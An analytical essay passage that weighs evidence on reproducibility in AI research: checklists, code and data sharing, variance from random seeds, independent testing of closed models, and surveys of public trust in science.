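More importantly, the estimate assumes that documentation works, so it cannot be evidence that it does. If code made no difference, and a second team could reproduce half of all papers with open data (the overall rate among the 22), the formula would still give 34% for 2014 and 46% for 2024. Most of the reported improvement comes from the gap between 86% and 33%, which are based on seven and 15 papers respectively.

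Even so, it is a better number than the 70% failure rate that Gundersen credited to Ioannidis in 2023. *Improving Reproducibility in AI Research* (Gundersen, Helmert and Hoos, 2024) cited Ioannidis's 2005 article for the weaker claim that AI is more prone to false findings than physics and about as prone as psychology, without giving a percentage.

### Whether checklists helped

Reproducibility checklists are the most visible result of Gundersen's campaign. The evidence for them looked encouraging when the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) adopted one in 2024. NeurIPS had introduced a checklist in 2019, and Pineau and colleagues reported that code sharing there rose from under 50% to nearly 75% in a year. Submissions grew by 40%, so the checklist did not seem to deter authors.

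For each of the five conferences, Coakley and colleagues compared the trends in the seven details before and after the conference introduced a checklist or, in one case, an optional statement, making 35 comparisons. If the forms had no effect, about half of the trends should have been steeper afterwards by chance, and 15 were (p = 0.84). Nine of the comparisons involve details that the conference's form did not ask about, but the result is similar without them, with 12 of the other 26 trends steeper.

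Hardware was the exception. The share of papers describing it began to rise faster at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS the yearly gain went from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. A form can easily prompt authors to name the processor they used. But Gundersen and colleagues had found no sign in 2025 that describing hardware mattered for reproducibility.

The test could have missed a real benefit. It compares slopes, so it would overlook a single jump of the kind Pineau and colleagues reported. It gives a tiny change the same weight as a large one, and for ICML, which adopted its checklist in 2023, the "after" trend is based on only two data points. Open data also had little room to grow. But sharing was clearly rising for years before any conference asked about it, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that the same movement toward sharing may have produced the checklists.

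Raff's criticism therefore still holds for checklists, even though Gundersen now has some evidence about sharing itself. Gundersen's data give no reason to think that the checklists sped up the change.

### Persuading authors or compelling them

As his evidence for sharing code and data grew, Gundersen became more willing to put pressure on authors. In 2023 he did not expect publishers to enforce sharing. In 2025 he and his co-authors proposed that authors who withhold code or data should have to explain why, and that editors might reject a paper if the reasons are poor. The 2026 paper keeps the demand for an explanation but does not mention rejection.

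Between those two statements, Gundersen helped write JAIR's policy, which is less strict. Authors must fill in the checklist, but Gundersen and colleagues say an article can be accepted without meeting every item if readers can see why. The journal also encourages abstracts with fixed headings and awards badges for open data, open code and reproducible research. Gundersen and colleagues admit that deciding whether articles qualify for badges adds to reviewers' work.

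JAIR's fourth measure is the most promising. Anyone may submit a report on an attempt to reproduce a JAIR article, and if the attempt succeeds, the original article gets a badge. The original authors have four weeks to respond, and the journal publishes their response alongside the report. Publishing these reports gives researchers a reason to check each other's work, for which they usually get little credit. It would also produce a growing set of real attempts to reproduce papers whose documentation is known, which is what the debate most lacks.

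The case for rejecting papers is less convincing. Code sharing rose from 13% to 69% in ten years without the threat of rejection, and many researchers who still don't share code may have good reasons. Requiring an explanation would at least show how many do.

### Companies and universities

Gundersen had expected company researchers to share less than academics, and he found that they did in papers from 2013 to 2016. Coakley and colleagues found the same pattern up to 2017. From 2018 onwards, papers with at least one author from industry documented more of the seven details than purely academic papers. Over the whole period, industry papers led in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, a difference that could easily be chance.

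Although industry leads on other details, academic papers were more likely to link to code, the detail that seemed to matter most, at all five conferences in 2024. Coakley and colleagues also note that the share of papers with industry authors has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021. Companies may now publish mainly the work they don't mind giving away. If so, their papers would look open even as the companies became more secretive overall.

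### The cost of checking

The 2025 team recorded 708 hours of work on 22 papers, or about 32 hours each, and usually did not finish. At that rate, trying once to reproduce each of the 12,026 papers the five conferences published in 2024 would take more than 200 working years. By contrast, Coakley and colleagues estimated that feeding all 56,800 papers into Gemini would cost only about $222, not including the cost of its answers. This difference is why the field has good figures on what authors share but very poor figures on what other people can reproduce.

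AI tools may narrow that gap. Coakley and colleagues point to OpenPub, which helps researchers repeat a study by generating notebooks of runnable code, and Reproscreener, which assesses whether a paper's computations look reproducible. They argue that such tools would work better if authors published in machine-readable form, with software and data properly labelled and every step of the workflow recorded.

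Inexpensive automated attempts at reproduction would let researchers properly test Gundersen's link between documentation and reproducibility, on thousands of recent papers instead of 22 old ones. They could also change which documentation matters. If a program can rebuild missing code in an afternoon, withheld code will hinder others less than it does now. Missing data would remain a problem, and Coakley and colleagues accept that privacy will keep some datasets closed.

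## Whether reproducible results make findings and systems trusted

Gundersen would expect trust in AI to grow if cheap tools let researchers reproduce thousands of AI papers. But "trust" could mean that a finding deserves belief, that a working system deserves reliance, or that people in fact trust the field. Reproducibility supports belief in findings more than reliance on systems, and nearly all the evidence on people's actual trust comes from outside AI.

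### Findings that depend on luck

A team can make a neural network's results repeatable by fixing the random seed. Anyone who reruns the code on the same set-up then gets the same accuracy, but another seed may give a different one. So a team can share everything, get an OR4 for identical output, and still be wrong about which method is better because its seed happened to favour one of them.

For *On Reporting Robust and Trustworthy Conclusions from Model Comparison Studies* (2023), Gundersen, Shamsaliei and colleagues trained state-of-the-art models for image classification and time-series prediction many times. They found that researchers can easily draw wrong conclusions from such experiments, and proposed several safeguards for studies where the competing models differ only slightly. One is to train each model at least 25 times, according to *Learning to be Reproducible* (2026), which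 Gundersen co-wrote with Ahmed, Samuel and colleagues.

An invented example shows what the extra runs achieve. Suppose methods A and B are equally good. Both average 94% accuracy, and the accuracy of each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so about two-thirds of runs land within half a point of 94%. If researchers train each method once, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of

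√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 points.

If the variation follows a bell curve, the scores will differ by more than 0.5 points in about 48% of such comparisons. According to Gundersen, many published gains are not much larger, so luck alone could produce some of them. Averaging 25 runs of each method divides the standard deviation by five, so a gap of more than 0.5 points appears about once in 2,500 comparisons.

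The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gap between the methods. If A is better by 0.1 points, B will still come out ahead in about 24% of comparisons with 25 runs of each method. Extra runs can also mislead if only one method gets them. If the two methods are equally good, but a team tries ten seeds for its own, reports the best result, and runs the rival once, its method will lead by almost 0.8 points on average.

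A significance test may not detect any of this. *Random effects during training*, a 2024 paper on programs that outline structures in medical scans, found that models from the same learning algorithm often differ "significantly" because of random effects alone. The usual test estimates whether one trained model would outperform another on more scans, but it can't show whether the method would do better again after retraining. The same limit applies to the test in the cats-and-dogs example, where the team trained each algorithm once.

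*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) distinguishes between comparing the best model that each design can produce and comparing the designs in general. To compare the best models, it makes more sense to draw many samples from the test data and see how often each model wins, because training with more seeds mostly adds inferior models. When comparing designs, varying only the seed covers just a "small biased slice" of the possible models, because researchers could also have chosen other settings. A company choosing between two finished models needs the first comparison, and a researcher choosing a method to build on needs the second. Gundersen's 25 runs help the researcher, but not if the rival method is badly tuned in all 25.

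They also take a lot of computing time. Ahmed and colleagues call that many runs impractical for large experiments. NTNU estimates that generating the practice games for 25 reconstructions of AlphaZero would take one graphics processor almost 400 years.

### From stable training to dependable systems

Ahmed and colleagues try to avoid that cost by making training less sensitive to luck. Training adjusts a network's weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Normally, in image classification, the loss measures only how wrong the predictions are. They add two penalties:

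loss = prediction error + a × (change in error since the previous pass through the data) + b × (spread of the scores for images of the same class)

The numbers a and b set the strength of each penalty. In one test, they trained a small network with 20 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 0.14 to 0.08. They report reductions of over 70% in some other tests, without losing accuracy.

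These results need some caution, partly because twenty runs is five fewer than the minimum that Gundersen and colleagues recommended in 2023. The published procedure for choosing a and b also uses accuracy on the test data, and Ahmed and colleagues list no separate validation set for the image experiments, although they write elsewhere that they minimised variation on validation data. If they did tune on the test images, that is data leakage, and the improvement in stability may be smaller than it looks.

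Ahmed and colleagues call robustness to randomness "a foundation for consistent and reliable behavior in real-world deployment". This seems too strong, because a hospital that buys a diagnostic system gets one trained model with fixed weights. If someone has tested that model properly, it matters little how models trained with other seeds would have performed. Variation between runs becomes a practical problem when the supplier retrains the system, because the new version may be worse than the one the hospital tested.

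Tests that report only an average can also hide differences between training runs. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied the randomness that hardware and software tools introduce into training. They found that overall accuracy hardly changed, but performance on some parts of the data changed much more. Suppose a system is tested on 10,000 patients, of whom 200 have a rare condition. One training run misdiagnoses 20 of the 200 and another misdiagnoses 40. If the two runs do equally well on everyone else, their overall accuracy differs by just 0.2 percentage points, but patients with the rare condition are twice as likely to be misdiagnosed in the second run.

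In 2019, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which Ahmed and colleagues cite in support of their work. Reproducibility is only one part of one requirement, technical robustness and safety, which also includes accuracy, reliability and resistance to attack. The group used the term to mean that an experiment behaves the same way when repeated under the same conditions, which is closer to repeatability than to Gundersen's reproducibility. The other six requirements are human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness, the wellbeing of society and the environment, and accountability.

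A system can be perfectly repeatable and still fail several of these. A recruitment program that marks down every applicant with a career gap will do so on every run, and probably also if another team retrains it on the same hiring records. A system built from adults' scans may misread a child's scan in the same way each time.

Repeatable behaviour does make such faults easier to prove. An auditor can submit the same job application twice, changing only the applicant's name. If the program always scores identical applications the same, any difference between the two scores must come from the name. If its scores vary at random, the auditor needs many trials to tell bias from noise.

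### Closed models and regulators

Independent checks are hardest for the leading language models, whose makers withhold the code and training data. Researchers who study one of these models can publish their prompts, scripts and the answers they received, but not the model itself. If the company changes or withdraws it, nobody else can repeat the study. Even while the model is available, outsiders can't retrain it with another seed or check whether the test questions were in its training data. A high score may therefore be the same on every rerun and still be partly due to leakage.

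Gundersen's funding conditions don't apply to these companies, but a regulator could require them to give independent inspectors confidential access to the model, the test procedures and the relevant data. That would arguably meet Gundersen's 2021 definition, which doesn't require publication. The public would have to trust the inspectors, because it couldn't check the results itself.

Inspectors could not practically train a leading model 25 times, but they could repeat the company's tests on the finished model. They would need to check whether the company's conclusion holds, for instance that the model almost never helps with a certain dangerous request. The model's answers would not have to match the originals word for word, since language models often answer the same prompt differently.

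Suppose a model fails once in every 1,000 attempts to make it misbehave. Inspectors who made 100 attempts would see no failures about 90% of the time, and a second such test would probably give the same result. They would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. So different teams can reproduce a safety claim simply because all their tests are too small.

### What the public makes of failed replications

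Gundersen's claim that irreproducible findings reduce trust has some support from psychology, where researchers have tested how people respond when they learn of such findings. *Replicability, Open Science, and a Pandemic* (Wingen, 2022) includes five online studies that Wingen ran with Berkessel and Englich and first published in 2020. All five used a real project in which psychologists repeated 100 published studies.

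In the first study, 271 people guessed on average that 61 of the 100 findings had held up. Those who guessed higher tended to trust psychologists more. In the second, Wingen and colleagues told participants that 39, 61 or 83 findings had held up. Average trust was 4.63, 4.94 and 5.26, on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference between the lowest and highest groups was statistically significant, and a third study found a similar difference.

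However, that comparison is between bad news and very good news. The middle group read a figure close to what people already expected, and its trust was not significantly higher than that of the group that got the bad news. Learning that replication rates are low may therefore reduce trust only slightly.

Wingen and colleagues then tested ways to restore trust. They told some participants that psychologists had become more open, sharing data and registering their plans in advance. They gave others an explanation for the failures. In the last study, they told one group that the reforms had worked and gave an invented figure, that 83 of 100 newer findings had held up. None of this raised trust significantly above the level in the group that read only about the failures, although the studies were too small to rule out modest effects.

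The texts were short, and fuller explanations may work better. In a later German experiment, one group watched an 11-minute video about the crisis and the reforms, while another watched a shorter version without the reforms. The first group trusted psychologists slightly more (5.2 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale) but trusted findings from before the crisis less (3.7 against 4.4). That is sensible if the older findings were less reliable, and people campaigning for trustworthy research should welcome it even though it lowers trust.

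Mede and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hendriks and colleagues (2020) in which news of a failed replication made people rate the original study as less credible and its authors as less trustworthy. In all these cases, people had to hear about the failure before it could affect their trust, so a false finding that nobody tries to reproduce doesn't lower trust in its authors. Gundersen's own warnings of a crisis could lower trust in AI research even as they help to improve it.

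Gundersen's 2023 claim that transparent research is easier to trust has mixed support. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier experiments. Rosman and colleagues found that sharing materials, data and code increased trust in two large German samples, but the effect was less consistent in follow-up work. Schneider and colleagues found that badges for open research increased trust among students and academics, but less so among the general public. Song and colleagues found that both academics and the public rated open research as more reliable.

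Wiechert and colleagues ran a test with invented criminal cases. Participants read a summary of memory research that pointed towards the suspect's innocence, then rated how reliable the research was and how likely the suspect was to be guilty. People with doctorates rated replications and meta-analyses, which pool many studies, as more reliable than single studies, while other participants saw no difference. Both groups rated studies with large samples as more reliable, but neither did so for studies with a plan registered in advance. None of these features changed participants' judgements of guilt, even when they rated the research as more reliable.

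None of these experiments were about AI research. They give some reason to expect that reproducible results would impress other researchers, Gundersen's main audience, but less reason to expect that they would impress the public.

### Whether trust in science is falling

Gundersen wrote in 2023 that trust in science was declining, and US figures supported this. The share of US adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in 2023. It has since stopped falling: Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, published in January 2026, puts it at 77%, about the same as a year earlier. The trend may be worse in other countries. In *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling*, an October 2026 newsletter about a survey of more than 140,000 people, Salisbury describes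 the United States as a surprising exception to a worldwide fall.

The pandemic and party politics seem likelier causes of the American decline in trust than irreproducible research, in AI or any other field. According to *The surprising truth about trust in science*, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community dropped sharply in 2022, seven years after psychologists published their 100 replications, and the drop was part of a wider loss of trust in institutions. Pew Research Center found that confidence in all eight groups it asked about, including journalists and business leaders, fell between 2020 and 2023. Among Republicans, confidence in scientists fell by 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021.

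Trust in AI systems is a separate matter. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults in which 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. Most were open to AI doing some medical and administrative work, but they largely wanted a human to review it. A company could release all the code and data behind a diagnostic system, and patients might still want a doctor to check the answer.
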